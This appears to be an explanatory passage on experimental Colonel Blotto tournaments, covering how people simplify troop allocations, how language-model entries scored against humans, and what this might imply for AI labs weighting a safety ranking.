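In Blotto games, people depart from equilibrium mainly in how they simplify the problem. For *Multi-Dimensional Iterative Reasoning in Action*, Arad and Rubinstein collected 6,533 entries to an online tournament from students in 25 countries and readers of an Israeli business newspaper. Each person divided 120 troops among six equally valuable battlefields and played once against everyone else in their group. The only prize was the announcement of the top three players' names.

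About 250 million divisions are possible, so nobody could compare them all. Arad and Rubinstein argue that people instead decide on a few features separately. People choose how many battlefields to reinforce with more than the even share of 20 troops, and then whether to use round numbers or go slightly above them. The table gives the students' results, with the average number of battlefields won.

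| Battlefields reinforced | Share of students | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 2.24 |
| 1 | 12% | 1.73 |
| 2 | 19% | 2.59 |
| 3 | 22% | 2.95 |
| 4 | 26% | 3.08 |
| 5 | 8% | 3.15 |

In this version a tie counts as a loss for both players. Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski later showed that the usual equilibrium, in which a battlefield is equally likely to get any number of troops from 0 to 40, survives this change. The equilibrium strategy wins 2.93 battlefields on average against itself and at least that many against any other strategy. Students who reinforced four or five battlefields did slightly better than this because their opponents were predictable. For example, 62% of the students' amounts ended in a zero, compared with 12% in equilibrium, so 21 or 31 troops often won a battlefield by one troop.

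Students also abandoned battlefields more often than in equilibrium. They sent at most one troop to about 20% of battlefields, compared with 5% for an equilibrium player. If labs planned the same way, total neglect of a safety ranking would be common even between two equal rivals, where the theory predicts it should be rare. The students may have done this partly because only the top three had their names announced, and a bold entry had a better chance of finishing there.

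The order of the battlefields also affected how students divided their budgets, although all six were worth the same. Students left the last one empty 22% of the time and each of the middle two 11% of the time. No equilibrium explains why a battlefield's position on the screen should affect how much students allocate to it.

Arad and Rubinstein's participants played only once, and people might come closer to equilibrium with practice. Ewerhart and Kaźmierowski simulated players who learn over many rounds and report that the results agree with the experimental data. Such learning needs many rounds against similar opponents, but labs release only a few major models a year and their rivals' budgets keep changing.

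Dagaev and colleagues found that people used rules of thumb in a tournament where each player divided 100 campaign trips among nine states. More than half of the players concentrated on exactly five states, the smallest number that wins a majority. None of the ten best entries put more than 23 trips in one state, which is close to the standard Blotto equilibrium's limit of twice the even share, or about 22. That equilibrium is only a rough guide here, because a player won a match by taking more states than the opponent and gained nothing from a larger margin.

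The researchers then reran the tournament with entries from language models, first with a few and then with 207, equal to the number of people. People could submit new entries for these tournaments but changed their entries little, even though half of their opponents in the last one were models. Players in equilibrium don't need to know who their opponents are, but these people weren't playing the equilibrium and could have gained by adapting to the models.

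People took all of the top ten places in each tournament. In the last tournament, people won an average of 4.63 states per match and the models won 4.37. The models relied on a few familiar numbers, and 43% of their amounts ended in a 1, probably because 100 trips divided among nine states is about 11 each.

The models' scores varied widely, however. The published scores imply that the average person earned about 238 points in the last tournament. The four best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, GPT-5 and o3, beat that, averaging between 268 and 294, but weaker models lowered the overall model average. Those four date from 2025, and newer models may well do better.

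Both tournaments gave every battlefield the same value, so they can't show whether people would devote a tenth of their budget to a safety ranking that carried a tenth of the reward.
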